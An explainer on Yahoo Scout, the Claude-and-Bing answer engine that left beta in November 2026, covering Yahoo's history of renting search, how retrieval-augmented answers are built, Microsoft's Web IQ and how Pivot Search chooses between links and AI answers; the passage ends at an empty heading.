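# Yahoo Scout: the AI answer engine inside Yahoo Search

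## What Yahoo announced in November 2026, and the history behind it

Yahoo Scout is an answer engine, a search service that replies to a question with a written answer and its sources instead of only a list of links. Yahoo launched Scout as a public beta in the United States in January 2026. On 10 November 2026, it ended the beta and made Scout part of a rebuilt Yahoo Search. Yahoo says Scout had delivered more than 3 billion answers by then. Editor and Publisher reprinted Yahoo's press release in *After delivering more than 3 billion answers, Yahoo Scout exits beta* (2026).

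Schwartz (2026), in *Yahoo Launches Pivot Search, Yahoo Scout App & More*, described the other releases. The new search page, Pivot Search, lets users switch between ordinary results and a Scout answer. It works on desktop and mobile web in the United States, the United Kingdom, "Europe and Switzerland", whereas the beta was for US users. Yahoo also released a mobile app in which people can talk to Scout aloud or add a photo to a question, and it is extending Scout so that readers of Yahoo Finance or Yahoo Sports can ask it questions without leaving the page. Schwartz's store links for the app lead to Yahoo's search app, which had carried Scout since January, so the app is probably a reworked version rather than a new one.

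### Lists of links, written answers and chatbots

A traditional search engine relies on an index. A program called a crawler follows links across the web and copies the pages it finds, and the index records which words appear on which pages, like the index at the back of a book. When someone types a query, the engine looks it up in the index, ranks the matching pages and displays a list of links. It does not search the live web at that moment, so a page the crawler has missed cannot appear. Indexes were already large a quarter of a century ago. In June 2000 Google's covered 560 million web pages in full and another 500 million addresses in part, according to BetaNews' *Google* (2000). Building an index and keeping it current costs so much that a company with a popular search box may prefer to rent another company's, as Yahoo has done for most of its existence.

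A large language model, by contrast, learns from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. It writes a reply one small piece at a time, computing each piece from the text so far. If it relies only on its training, it has no access to this morning's share price, and its false sentences are as fluent as its true ones.

An answer engine combines a search engine with a language model. Yahoo's *The 30-Year Head Start* gives the example of asking Scout why Lucid Group's shares are moving today. An ordinary search engine would return links to news stories and price pages, and the user would open a few of them to work out the cause. An answer engine retrieves similar material, and its language model uses it to write an explanation, which is displayed with links to the sources. Scout uses Anthropic's Claude as its language model and the web index from Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

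An answer engine is harder to distinguish from a general chatbot. A chatbot such as ChatGPT handles almost any text task, from drafting a letter to writing code, and may reply from its training alone, but it can also search the web and cite what it finds. Search Engine Land's *Yahoo debuts Scout, an AI search and companion experience*, also by Schwartz, put Scout in the same class as ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. The difference is mostly one of emphasis. Near Media's *Scout*, an outside review, called the product a genuine hybrid of AI and traditional search because it has a conversational interface but displays links prominently, and often refers users to websites when another service might try to answer everything itself.

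Yahoo's chief executive, Jim Lanzone, told the Associated Press that Scout does not imitate human conversation so that users can "have a fake personal relationship with it" (Liedtke, 2026, *Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone on 'the white whale of turnarounds'*). This seems slightly at odds with what Yahoo had told Search Engine Land two months earlier, that it wanted to give Scout a real personality. Much of the personality Schwartz found in Scout was decorative, such as an animated homepage icon that might be a cowboy hat, a crystal ball or a walking cartoon brain.

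### How Yahoo came to rent its search engine

Yahoo began as a directory of websites that Jerry Yang and David Filo built as graduate students at Stanford University. The directory held only the sites that someone had added, and Yahoo soon looked to other firms to search the rest of the web. On 5 June 1996, Yahoo announced a letter of intent with Digital Equipment Corporation to make Digital's AltaVista its preferred search engine (Yahoo, 1996). By 2000, its search supplier was Inktomi.

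Yahoo replaced Inktomi with Google as its search supplier in 2000. Liedtke's account has Yahoo turning to another company for search technology that year, but it was already relying on Inktomi. Yahoo announced the Google agreement on 26 June, as Computerworld's *Google, Claiming Largest Index, Tapped by Yahoo* noted, and kept its own directory alongside. In Yahoo's release, Jeff Mallett, then its president, cited Google's ability to grow with the web as a reason for the choice. Yahoo (2000) reported on 10 July that the integration was complete. Google was still smaller than its search rivals, with 10 million queries a day compared with 50 million for Inktomi and 55 million for AltaVista, according to Computerworld. Yahoo also promoted Google's brand on its own site, which introduced its users to a future rival.

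According to Liedtke, Yahoo declined to buy Google for $1 million in 1998. In 2002 it offered $3 billion, but Google's founders wanted $5 billion.

Yahoo then bought two companies to build its own search engine. It acquired Inktomi in December 2002 and Overture, which supplied search advertising, in July 2003, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Timeline* (2009). Yahoo switched from Google to the new engine in February 2004, according to a post from the time on the technology forum Slashdot that appears in DuckDuckGo's search results. In the post, Giorgio Baresi wrote that Yahoo had dropped Google "in the last hours" for an engine that mainly used Inktomi's technology, with sponsored results from Overture. Yahoo launched its own crawler, Slurp, the same week.

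According to MIT Technology Review's *Yahoo seeks Google's aid after Microsoft talks die*, Yahoo had spent more than $2 billion acquiring and improving its own system, and a two-week trial in April 2008 confirmed that Google's technology would bring in more revenue. Yahoo still intended to process every search request itself. It also turned down Microsoft's $44.6 billion takeover bid that year.

On 29 July 2009 Yahoo agreed to give up its own search engine. Under a ten-year agreement, Bing would become the exclusive source of web results and search advertising technology for Yahoo's sites, and Microsoft would receive an exclusive ten-year licence to Yahoo's core search technologies (Microsoft press release, 2009). In a joint statement, the companies said they expected the deal to add about $500 million to Yahoo's annual operating income and save $200 million in capital spending (TradeArabia,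 *Microsoft, Yahoo in 10-year Web search deal*, 2009). *Yahoo Ad Deal Struck* (Directions on Microsoft, 2009) put the savings on infrastructure and development in the billions. Investors seem to have hoped for more, since Yahoo's shares fell by over 7 percent before the market opened that day. The companies finalised the agreement on 4 December (Boulton, *Microsoft, Yahoo Consummate Search Deal*, 2009).

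Yahoo then changed owners twice. Verizon, the telephone company, bought its online operations in 2017 for $4.5 billion and tried without success to combine them with AOL. Apollo Global Management, a private equity firm, bought Yahoo for $5 billion in September 2021. Yahoo's market value had peaked at $125 billion in early 2000. Under Apollo, Lanzone sold publications such as TechCrunch, shut down AOL's dial-up internet service and overhauled the email and fantasy sports products. He calls the result "very profitable" without giving figures, and expects Yahoo to return to the stock market at some point.

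Yahoo attributes Scout's quick development to search technology "forged from three decades" of running one of the internet's largest search services. It has run a search page for most of that time, so it could learn what people search for and which results they choose, even when another company supplied the index. But Yahoo supplied its own web results for only five to eight years, from 2004 until the handover to Bing, which Directions on Microsoft expected to take up to two years. Search Engine Land wrote that Yahoo had done no search technology work of its own between the 2009 deal and Scout. Yahoo, however, lists its systems for interpreting queries and ranking content among the parts that Scout inherited. Neither disputes that the web index is still Microsoft's.

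### From a six-month project to general release

Before joining Yahoo, Lanzone was chief executive of the search engine Ask.com for many years. Yahoo had hinted for about three years that it might return to search. In Fast Company Middle East's *Yahoo claps back on AI search engines with Yahoo Scout*, Lanzone described the choice as whether to "keep outsourcing or build the AI layer ourselves". In building that layer, Yahoo did not set out to replace Bing's index or to train a large language model to rival Claude.

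Eric Feng led the work as general manager of the Yahoo Research Group, which created Scout. Feng had previously worked on search at Microsoft's research labs and co-founded the video start-up Mojiti. Hulu bought Mojiti in 2007, and Feng then became Hulu's first chief technology officer. Yahoo acquired Feng's latest company about six months before the January launch, and Search Engine Land described the first version of Scout as a six-month project.

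Feng's team moved quickly partly because it reused existing pieces of Yahoo, such as the stock charts in Yahoo Finance, and wrote new code around them. Designers and engineers used AI tools to build working prototypes instead of static drawings, so executives could try a feature before it was finished. The staff were spread over several time zones, so an engineer in London could approve a fix in the morning that a colleague in San Francisco had submitted the night before. All of this comes from Yahoo's promotional account, but it is plausible.

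The beta opened on 27 January 2026, on its own website and inside the Yahoo Search app. Yahoo (2026) launched it together with the Scout Intelligence Platform, which uses the same technology in Yahoo's other products, for instance to summarize emails or explain why a stock has moved. Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* warned that Google and OpenAI already dominated the market. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Yahoo gave no end date for the beta. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) quoted Lanzone as saying "This is just V1" and gathered early reactions, including complaints about poor sources.

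MyScout followed six weeks later, on 11 March. It is a homepage for logged-in users, with tiles showing, for example, their latest emails, the stocks they follow and their teams' scores. Users can add a tile for nearly any query. Yahoo (2026) presented it as the first personalised homepage from any AI answer engine. Axios' *Yahoo debuts personalized AI homepage MyScout* (2026) confirms the date but attributes that claim to Yahoo. Scout remained a beta for US users.

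On 3 June Lanzone announced two more tools on stage at a conference in New York (Axios, *Yahoo launches AI tools for NBA fans and investors*, 2026). "Ask Kevin O'Connor" answered questions about the NBA draft by drawing on the Yahoo Sports analyst's work and imitating his writing style. Yahoo planned to withdraw it by the end of the month. "Ask Yahoo Scout" answers questions about stocks, markets and companies inside Yahoo Finance. Lanzone called the tools the first products in "Scout as a service", the plan to bring the answer engine to every Yahoo property. However, Yahoo Finance had carried a stock analysis feature under the Scout name since January.

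The general release in November came a little over nine months after the beta opened. Yahoo said in the announcement that it had used the time to improve the quality and accuracy of answers, make responses faster, and ensure that each one includes prominent links to its sources. It gave no error rates, response times or click counts, and neither did Schwartz, who quoted the release at length the same day.

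Yahoo also did not publish a baseline in January for measuring the change. It told Search Engine Land then that it believed Scout's rate of hallucinations (statements that are false or unsupported by the sources) would be "very low" compared with other AI engines, and that it did not yet know how often users would click through to publishers.

Outside observers did report on Scout's links early on. Axios reported in January that every response came with citations. Schwartz, who had early access, asked Scout for sources on a topic and found that the reply lacked links in places that clearly called for them. Yahoo agreed when Schwartz pointed this out, and it may well have fixed the problem since the beta. In November, Yahoo also claimed that Scout makes links more prominent than any other AI answer engine does. Supporting that claim would require a side-by-side comparison, and Yahoo cited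 none.

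## How Scout produces an answer

Yahoo has published the order of Scout's steps but little about how each one works. Scout turns a question into several searches, collects material from Yahoo's own services and from Bing, and passes it to Claude. It then combines Claude's text with charts, tables, maps and images. Most answer engines follow this general design, called retrieval-augmented generation, so standard practice helps explain some of what Yahoo hasn't published. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* explains how the company retrieves web material for language models. It describes Web IQ, a newer service that Yahoo may or may not use, so it is a better guide to the technique than to Scout.

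| Step | Goes in | Comes out | What Yahoo has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | The user's words | Several searches | The step, but not how it works |
| Search the web | The searches | Web text with addresses and dates | The supplier, Bing |
| Add Yahoo's material | The searches | Prices, company facts, news | The kinds of data |
| Select the evidence | Everything retrieved | A prompt short enough for the model | Only that Yahoo has a ranking system |
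| Write the answer | The prompt | Text | The model family, Claude |
| Lay out the page | Text, sources, data | An answer with links and graphics | The kinds of graphics, but not how links are matched to sentences |

Suppose a carmaker called Norvane Motors cuts its delivery forecast on a Tuesday morning and its shares fall 8 percent. At 2 p.m., a user asks Scout, "Why did Norvane fall today?" The company, figures and searches in this example are fictional.

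### From one question to several searches

The user's sentence would make a poor search query because it doesn't contain the words "delivery forecast", and an index can't use "today" until a program replaces it with a date. Yahoo says its existing query understanding system identifies the intent behind a question, and that Scout refines the request into "multiple specialized searches". Yahoo does not say whether a language model or older software writes these searches. In most answer engines, a program gives a language model the question, the date and any earlier messages in the conversation, and prompts it to write a handful of queries.

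For Norvane, these might be "Norvane Motors announcement" with the date, "Norvane Motors analyst rating" and "carmaker shares today", which would show whether the whole industry fell. Scout would also need to request the share price from Yahoo Finance.

A mistake at this point affects every later step. If there is also a Norvane Mining, Scout could retrieve good evidence about the wrong company. Yahoo's knowledge graph, a database of people, companies and other things and how they are related, should help prevent this. Yahoo says it covers more than 1 billion entities. The problem should be smaller still in Yahoo Finance, because the reader is usually on a page about a particular company. Schwartz reports that Scout's suggested questions there depend on what the reader is viewing.

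False premises are harder to catch. If Norvane's shares actually rose, a search for why they fell may return articles about an earlier fall, and the answer could explain a drop that did not happen. Checking the price before looking for a cause would prevent this, but Yahoo has not said whether Scout does so.

### Searching the web through Bing

Scout sends its web searches to Bing's grounding API, a paid service that returns retrieved material to other companies' programs. Grounding means giving a language model retrieved documents or data to base its answer on. Microsoft says Web IQ returns titles, web addresses, text snippets, timestamps and provenance (a record of where the material came from) for each query. The service Scout used at launch presumably returns something similar, since Scout needs web addresses to link to pages.

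Search engines traditionally find candidates by matching words and then use a slower model to reorder them. Microsoft says large systems are moving to a first stage that matches meaning. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and does the same for the query. During training, the model learns to give similar vectors to texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The usual measure of how close a query *q* is to a passage *x* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

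$$s(q,x)=\frac{f(q)\cdot f(x)}{\lVert f(q)\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

Here *f* is the embedding model. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. With two numbers per vector, a query at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (−4, 3) scores 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The method can match "Norvane fell" to "shares in the carmaker slid" although they have no words in common.

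Comparing a query with every passage on the web would take too long, so the software links each vector to some of its neighbours in advance. At search time it follows those links towards the query, checking only a small fraction of the collection. This method, called approximate nearest neighbour search, occasionally misses the best match. Microsoft's version, DiskANN, can keep most of the data on disk instead of in more expensive memory. Adding and deleting passages can damage the network of links, which is a problem for news. Microsoft says its latest version makes new content searchable within a few milliseconds and does not need a full rebuild.

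That speed helps only once Bing's crawler has fetched the page where Norvane published its forecast. Microsoft says of its own service that no amount of modelling can make up for an incomplete or stale index.

Matching by meaning is also unreliable for separating today's news from older news. An article about Norvane cutting its forecast in April and one about the cut this morning have nearly the same meaning, and so nearly the same vector. The system also needs to filter or rank by date, and it can still return old news as current if a site has put a new date on an old article.

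Yahoo told Search Engine Land that the index is Bing's but the ranking is its own. Bing must already rank pages or passages to choose the few it returns, so Yahoo cannot be ranking the whole web. Yahoo most likely reorders what Bing sends and decides how to mix it with material from Yahoo's own services. If so, Yahoo could demote a poor source that Bing returned but could not promote a good one that Bing left out.

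### Adding Yahoo's data and fitting everything in

Yahoo's own material consists of text and structured data, such as live share prices and facts about companies. Yahoo publishes 30,000 licensed stories and other items a day, according to Fast Company Middle East. Structured data is valuable for grounding answers because a price from a feed comes with a time and a unit, whereas a price in an article may be hours old. In June, Axios reported that Yahoo Finance's "Ask Yahoo Scout" likewise uses the site's news and data, along with other online sources.

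For Norvane, this step would supply the 8 percent fall, the time it began and perhaps a news agency's story about the forecast. Bing may also return the same story, because many sites republish agency stories. Unless Scout removes duplicates, one report could look like several independent ones.

Prepared analysis can also lag behind the live price. The headlines in Yahoo Finance's "Analysis by Yahoo Scout" feature refresh every ten minutes, which is quick for most purposes but slow for a share that is falling sharply.

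Scout then has to select how much of this material to give the model. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and the limit covers Yahoo's instructions, the conversation so far and the retrieved material. Engineers measure it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which average about four characters in English. Microsoft tested the speed of Web IQ with ten results of up to 10,000 characters each, or up to about 25,000 tokens per search. Four such searches could total about 100,000 tokens. Many current models accept that much, but each token adds cost and delay, and most of the text on a typical web page is irrelevant to the question.

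The usual remedy is to send passages instead of pages. Twenty 600-character passages would take up about 3,000 tokens. A second, slower model often chooses them by reading the query together with each candidate and scoring the pair, which is more accurate than comparing vectors computed separately for the query and the passage. Yahoo mentions a content ranking system but has not disclosed how many passages Scout uses, how long they are or how it scores them.

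Splitting pages into passages can cause errors. If "The company lowered its forecast by a tenth" is separated from the name Norvane and the date at the top of the page, it could be attributed to the wrong company or date. Microsoft says Web IQ keeps enough of the surrounding context for a passage to make sense away from its page. Limiting the number of passages can also exclude the most important one. If Scout kept twenty passages and the company's own statement ranked twenty-first, the answer would rest on commentary.

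### Writing the answer and attaching the sources

Claude receives the assembled prompt and generates a reply one token at a time, and the retrieved passages influence the computation of each one. With this morning's report in the prompt, "delivery forecast" becomes a very likely continuation of "Norvane fell after it cut its". Without the report, the model might continue with whatever its training data most often connected with falling car shares.

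Grounding gives the model better material to work from, but it does not check the answer. Suppose an analyst downgraded Norvane at noon, after most of the fall. Both events are in the prompt, and the model could write a fluent sentence that reports both correctly but wrongly presents the downgrade as the cause of the fall. People using an ordinary results page can notice a bad result and skip it. In an answer engine, as Microsoft points out, missing or outdated material leads to errors of reasoning, which are harder to see.

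Fast Company Middle East reported at launch that Scout can answer from what Claude learned in training as well as from retrieved text. This is reasonable for a question about how search engines work, where the answer changes slowly, but risky for Norvane, since the training data may contain last year's forecast. Yahoo told Search Engine Land that it had built in many guardrails against hallucinations and that its entity graph and news content ground the responses. It did not explain what the guardrails do, and judging how well they work would require measured error rates.

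Yahoo has also not described how Scout attaches citations to sentences. Two methods are common. In the first, a program numbers the passages before sending them to the model and instructs the model to write the relevant number after each sentence. Software then replaces each number with a link to the address stored with that passage. In the second, the model writes the answer first, and a separate program compares each sentence with the passages and links to the closest match.

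Both methods can produce a link that supports a sentence less well than it appears to. A model that adds its own citation numbers can pick the wrong one, or cite a passage that supports only half the sentence. For example, "Norvane fell after cutting its forecast and losing a supplier" might link to an article that mentions only the forecast. Matching afterwards finds a passage that resembles the sentence, but the model may have gotten the claim from somewhere else. A sentence from Claude's training has no retrieved passage behind it, so any link on it would be a coincidence or an error. Axios reported at launch that every response includes citations, but this doesn't guarantee a source for every claim.

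In the last step, Scout lays out the answer. In *Yahoo Scout looks like a more web-friendly take on AI search*, Pierce (2026) asked Scout for the latest on a winter storm. Scout returned a one-paragraph summary, three sections of detail about Pierce's town and the forecast, and a list of recent news. Near Media found a similar pattern across many searches, with a short text first, then a table or comparison grid, then bulleted lists. Answers often included a map for local searches or a price graphic for shares.

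Graphics such as share charts probably do not pass through the language model. In such systems, the model or another program usually specifies the type of graphic and its subject, here a one-day chart for Norvane, and ordinary software draws it from live data. Scout's reuse of Yahoo Finance charts fits this design, which protects the chart from the model's mistakes. But the text and the chart can differ. For example, the text may still show 8 percent, the figure at two o'clock, after the chart has updated to 9 percent.

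Fast Company Middle East noticed that Scout strongly tends to present information in comparative tables. The retrieved passages may not cover every cell in a table. If the model fills in the tables itself, as in most such products, it then has to leave those cells blank or supply something from its training.

In early testing, Schwartz could not get Scout to produce a stock chart, although Yahoo had shown one in a live demonstration. Scout did produce a weather chart and a chart in an answer about whether the New York Jets might win a Super Bowl in the next ten years. Schwartz guessed that Yahoo was still working on the stock feature.

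### What Yahoo controls and what it rents

Microsoft crawls the web, maintains the index and makes the first selection from it. Anthropic trains Claude and so determines much of how well it reasons, how fast it runs and which requests it refuses. Yahoo interprets the question, supplies its own data, ranks the evidence and designs the page. It also claims the responses as its own, although Claude writes the sentences. Yahoo controls the instructions and evidence that Claude receives, and what happens to the text afterwards. Search Engine Land wrote that Yahoo had customized Claude, but did not say whether this involved further training or only instructions and data. Yahoo says that user data is not used to train Claude or Bing, according to Fast Company Middle East.

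Lanzone told Pierce that Yahoo did not build its own model because doing so would be very expensive and because he thinks Yahoo serves its users best with the grounding and personalization data it can add "on top of other people's models". Feng said Yahoo adds its content, data and personality to Claude. Lanzone also told Fast Company Middle East that being late hardly mattered because Scout was meant for people who already search on Yahoo.

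Liedtke of the Associated Press called Yahoo's use of Anthropic's technology "a tacit admission that it's behind the curve". This is fair about Yahoo's position in AI research, and Lanzone does not really dispute it. He told Liedtke that "we didn't invent AI in the first place". Licensing was still a defensible decision. Yahoo had outsourced its web search since 2009, and would have needed a great deal of money and time to train a competitive model, then had to keep replacing it as rivals improved.

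Lanzone's case depends on how much Yahoo's data adds. Search Engine Land wrote that the same searches on Anthropic's own service would not come close to the experience on Scout, but it did not show a comparison. Yahoo probably has a real advantage for share prices and sports scores, where it has live data and working charts. The advantage is likely much smaller for a question such as how to remove a wine stain, where the useful material is on the open web or already in the model. A fair test would give Claude the same questions with Bing's results alone, and then with Yahoo's data added.

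Licensing also leaves Yahoo dependent on companies that compete with it. Liedtke lists Anthropic's Claude among Scout's rivals, and Microsoft has both Bing and its Copilot assistant. Yahoo was in a similar position with Google in 2000, but it can switch suppliers more easily now because a language model is easier to replace than a web index. A new model can use the same passages, though Yahoo would have to rewrite and retest its instructions to the model.

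### Whether Scout still uses Claude

In January Yahoo said that Scout's "primary foundational AI model" was Claude, which it had chosen for speed, clarity, judgment and safety. "Primary" implies that Scout also uses at least one other model, perhaps for simpler jobs such as writing search queries, but Yahoo did not name any.

*The 30-Year Head Start* identifies the model as Anthropic's Haiku and gives speed and safety guardrails as the reasons for the choice. Haiku is the line of smaller, faster and cheaper models in the Claude family. It suits this job because the model mostly has to read and summarize when the evidence is already in the prompt, and a free service with millions of users has to respond quickly. Near Media found Scout typically faster than Google's Gemini. However, a smaller model is generally more likely to make mistakes when sources conflict or a cause is unclear, as with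 Norvane's downgrade.

Yahoo gave no version number for Haiku. The undated article mentions the March launch of MyScout and describes Scout as still in beta, so it predates the November release. Schwartz's report on that release, which quotes Yahoo at length, mentions neither Claude nor Bing. Claude was probably still the main model in November, because Yahoo had announced the partnership prominently and Schwartz reported no replacement. But Yahoo could have switched to a newer Haiku or a larger Claude model during the year without users being able to tell.

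### Web IQ and what Scout buys from Microsoft

In June 2026, while Scout was in beta, its web search supplier, Microsoft, launched Web IQ, a set of grounding APIs that Microsoft calls a search engine for AI systems. Web IQ is mainly for AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps and may search many times. Ten searches in a row mean ten delays, so saving a little time on each one adds up. At the same event, Microsoft announced a work assistant called Microsoft Scout, which is separate from Yahoo Scout.

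Web IQ searches Bing's index with a rebuilt system. According to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Web IQ Gives AI Agents Bing Grounding APIs*, it returns passages and structured pieces of evidence instead of full pages, which reduces the text a model has to process. Microsoft says that in its own tests from five data centres, 95 percent of requests finished in under 165 milliseconds, nearly 2.5 times as fast as the next best service. It also reports that Web IQ did better than competitors across 3,000 sample queries on "grounding satisfaction", a measure it devised of whether the evidence is complete, fresh and authoritative.

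It is unclear whether Yahoo has switched. Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo Scout Slighted By Microsoft Scout?* (2026) raised the question the day after the launch coverage began but could not answer it. It quotes Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's president of search, as saying that the APIs in Web IQ already powered "nearly all AI agents and chatbots in the industry". Taken literally, that might well include Scout. But Search Engine Journal noted that Microsoft did not even say in its announcement whether its own Copilot used Web IQ, and Ribas may have been counting older services that share the same foundations.

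Yahoo had no obvious need to move to Web IQ, because Microsoft says its earlier product, Grounding with Bing, remains available to existing customers. Microsoft also says Web IQ gives developers full control over how they use the results, which implies that the earlier product gives them less. Less control would be a little puzzling in Scout's case, because Yahoo claims to do its own ranking and would need access to the individual results. Yahoo may have a special arrangement as a long-standing partner, or its "Bing grounding API" may be a different service from the standard one.

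A switch would probably make Scout faster and reduce the text it sends to Claude, but it would not make Yahoo less dependent on Microsoft.

Web IQ's availability to other companies may matter more to Yahoo than its own use of the service. Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026) announced on 17 November that the service was open to all customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, at lower prices. Microsoft also added weather, places and commerce data. Yahoo says its own services give Scout an advantage in subjects including weather and shopping, but a competitor can now buy data on both from Microsoft, Yahoo's supplier.

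## How Yahoo Search chooses between links and an AI answer

Pivot Search, the rebuilt Yahoo Search, estimates whether links or an AI answer would better suit each query, and the user can switch to the other. Pivot Search makes this estimate because many people don't want a written answer when they search. Someone looking for a bank's login page, for example, needs one link, and waiting for Claude to describe the bank would slow them down.

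Yahoo's emphasis has shifted slightly since January. Lanzone told Fast Company Middle East that month that all of the launch effort had gone into "the evolution of Yahoo search into Yahoo Scout", which suggested that the answer engine would eventually replace Yahoo Search. In November, Feng said that "search is about more than AI" and that people need a website at some times, and an explanation or a deeper exploration of a topic at others.

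### From the search box to the answer

During the beta, users who wanted an AI answer had to choose Scout before they searched. Siegler's *Yahoo Scouts a New UI Path for AI* quotes Pierce's description of Scout as a tab in Yahoo's search engine, and Near Media noted a toggle in the mobile app.

Pivot Search instead offers an AI answer in the search suggestions. When a user types a query such as "heat pump or gas boiler for a small house", Yahoo Search evaluates it and, if a written answer seems useful, includes a Scout answer among the suggestions. If the user picks it, Scout retrieves material and writes a reply. Otherwise the user gets traditional results. The user can switch between the two views without leaving Yahoo Search. Schwartz quotes Yahoo's examples of queries that benefit from an AI answer, which are comparing two options and following step-by-step instructions.

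Suggestions normally appear while someone is still typing, so the software probably has to make its first estimate from an unfinished query. "Heat pump" could become "heat pump repair near me", which calls for a list of local firms, or a question comparing heat pumps with boilers. A suggestion is a low-risk way to handle this uncertainty, because a bad one only takes up a line on the screen.

Yahoo has not explained what happens when someone ignores the suggestions and presses Enter. The results page may still contain some AI text. In January, Yahoo planned to add summaries written by Scout to its search results, which Near Media compared to Google's AI Overviews. Yahoo Search had AI answers before Scout, and Search Engine Roundtable reported in February 2025 that they had begun to show links to their sources. If the summaries are still there, some pages of "traditional results" open with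 an AI answer that the user didn't request.

The layout also adapts to the user. Yahoo says "the configuration changes with user's preference", but has not said whether the page follows the user's latest choice or Yahoo adjusts it based on repeated choices. In the first case, someone who switches to Scout would see the answer fill the screen. In the second, the page would start to favour answers for a person who usually picks them. This would be more useful for people with settled habits, but it could also show them an AI answer when they want a link. For example, someone who likes AI answers for recipes may still want a plain link to their bank.

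Other search engines give users more explicit control. Kagi, a paid search engine without ads, shows an AI summary of the top results when a query ends with a question mark. DuckDuckGo lets users turn off AI answers in search entirely. Both methods are more predictable than an automatic estimate, but users have to know about them.

### Why a search engine sorts queries

The same search box receives very different requests, and the best response to one can be a poor response to another.

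The simplest query is a request for a known website, which search specialists call navigational. Someone who types "Netflix login" has already chosen a destination, so the results should show Netflix's sign-in page first. A written answer could only delay them or, worse, link to the wrong page.

A search for "How tall is Mount Fuji?" should return the height, 3,776 metres, and a link to a source. A language model can supply the number, but a database can do it faster and with less risk of error, so factual questions like this don't necessarily need Scout.

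A user choosing between a heat pump and a gas boiler needs to know the purchase price, running costs and installation work for each, and when one is better than the other. No single page or number answers that question, so a Scout answer with a comparison table could save the user from opening half a dozen pages. It should still link to those pages, because prices and subsidies vary by country and change often.

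Short queries are harder to sort. A person who types only the name of a carmaker may want its website, its share price or the day's news. Search engines commonly use past clicks to estimate which is most likely. If 940 of every 1,000 people who search for "Netflix login" click the same result, that suggests they want a particular site. If people who ask about boilers spread their clicks over a dozen sites, that suggests no single page settles the question. Phrases such as "how to" and the length of the query are also useful clues. Yahoo told Search Engine Land that it expected queries in Scout to be longer than those in Yahoo Search.

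Search Engine Land also wrote that Yahoo's data on queries and behaviour lets it categorize queries more accurately. This is plausible, given how long Yahoo has run a search page, but the company has not disclosed which clues Pivot Search uses or how often its estimates are wrong. There also seems to be no outside test of those estimates.

### What a wrong guess costs

If a search engine gives an AI answer to someone who wanted a link, they have to wait for the text or scroll past it, and the company pays for an answer that nobody reads. There is also a small chance of real harm, for example if the answer gives an outdated phone number for their bank and they call it.

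If the engine gives only links to someone who wanted an explanation, that person has to open several pages and work out the answer. Some will ask a chatbot instead. UCLA Anderson Review summarizes a study in which people who adopted chatbots stopped entering their questions into Google but kept using it for navigational searches. Search advertising held steady because the ads came with those navigational searches. Yahoo probably faces the same pattern. It could lose the questions if it answers them badly, and it has advertising to protect on the searches where people just want a link.

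A simple calculation shows how the two costs interact. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants a written answer, *a* the time lost when someone who wanted links gets an answer first, and *b* the time lost when someone who wanted an answer gets links first. Leading with the answer saves time on average when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose it takes 5 seconds to scroll past an unwanted answer and 95 seconds to piece together a comparison from links. The threshold is then 5 percent, so the engine should lead with an answer if more than 5 percent of users want one. If a button lets the user get from the links to an answer in 5 seconds, *b* falls from 95 to 5 and the threshold rises to 50 percent.

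These numbers are invented, and Yahoo has not published any such rule. But the calculation gives a good reason for Pivot Search's design. When switching is easy, a wrong guess wastes less time, so Yahoo can show links more often without failing the people who want an explanation. This works only if users notice the switch. The formula also measures only time, and a false answer that someone believes can do far more harm than wasting 95 seconds.

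### Does Scout underpin all of Yahoo Search?

Yahoo Search does not produce an AI answer for every search. By Yahoo's description of Pivot Search, the suggestions offer Scout for questions that would benefit from it, and Feng acknowledges that some people just need a website. Yahoo's press release, as reprinted by Editor and Publisher, could easily be read otherwise, because its headline describes Scout as leaving beta "to underpin all of Yahoo Search" and its text calls Scout "fully integrated" into the rebuilt product.

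A weaker reading is that Scout is available throughout Yahoo Search and users can switch to it from any query. This fits Yahoo's description, at least in the places where the new version works. But Yahoo's example concerns queries that suit an AI answer, and it is less clear whether someone who searches for "Netflix login" can also switch to Scout.

Yahoo could also mean that Scout's technology processes every query, including those that return a list of links. Yahoo says the new search evaluates each query, but it also says Scout inherited its query understanding system from older search technology. If Pivot Search uses that system to sort queries, it would be at least as accurate to say that Yahoo Search underpins Scout.

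Yahoo does not appear to have published the share of searches that lead to an AI answer. The total of more than 3 billion answers is not enough to calculate it, because Yahoo did not give the number of searches over the same period or specify whether the total includes Scout's work in products such as Finance and Mail. Yahoo also announced the total on the day it launched Pivot Search, so nearly all of those answers must date from the beta, when people reached Scout in other ways. Separate figures for how often Yahoo offered an AI answer and how often users accepted one would be useful. The share of users who switched back to links would give some idea of how often Yahoo's first guess was wrong.

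### Where it works, and what the app adds

Schwartz says the new Yahoo Search works in the US, the UK, "Europe and Switzerland". Since the UK and Switzerland are listed separately, "Europe" probably means the European Union or the slightly larger European Economic Area, neither of which includes them. Countries such as Canada and Australia are not on the list, so "all of Yahoo Search" is also limited to certain places.

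Serving Europe also makes sorting queries harder. The software has to recognize a comparison or a request for instructions in German or Italian as reliably as in English, and past clicks are likely to be scarcer in smaller languages. The parts of Yahoo's announcement that Schwartz quotes do not mention languages.

The Scout app for iPhone and Android adds voice conversations and questions about photos to the website's mix of links and answers. For example, a user could photograph a houseplant and ask what is wrong with it. The app also shows the day's trending topics and digests from Yahoo News, which people can read without searching.

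Voice and photo queries change the choice between links and answers. A list of ten links is tedious to listen to, so a spoken question nearly always calls for a spoken answer. The user may never look at the sources, even if the app displays them. A photo contains no search terms, so in most systems a model has to interpret the image before a web search can begin. Schwartz's report does not cover how the app handles either problem.

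Voice also makes Scout less distinct from chatbots that simulate human conversation, a contrast Lanzone drew in March. The new feature doesn't contradict Lanzone outright, though, because a spoken exchange can be impersonal, such as one about train times.

### How Google's design compares

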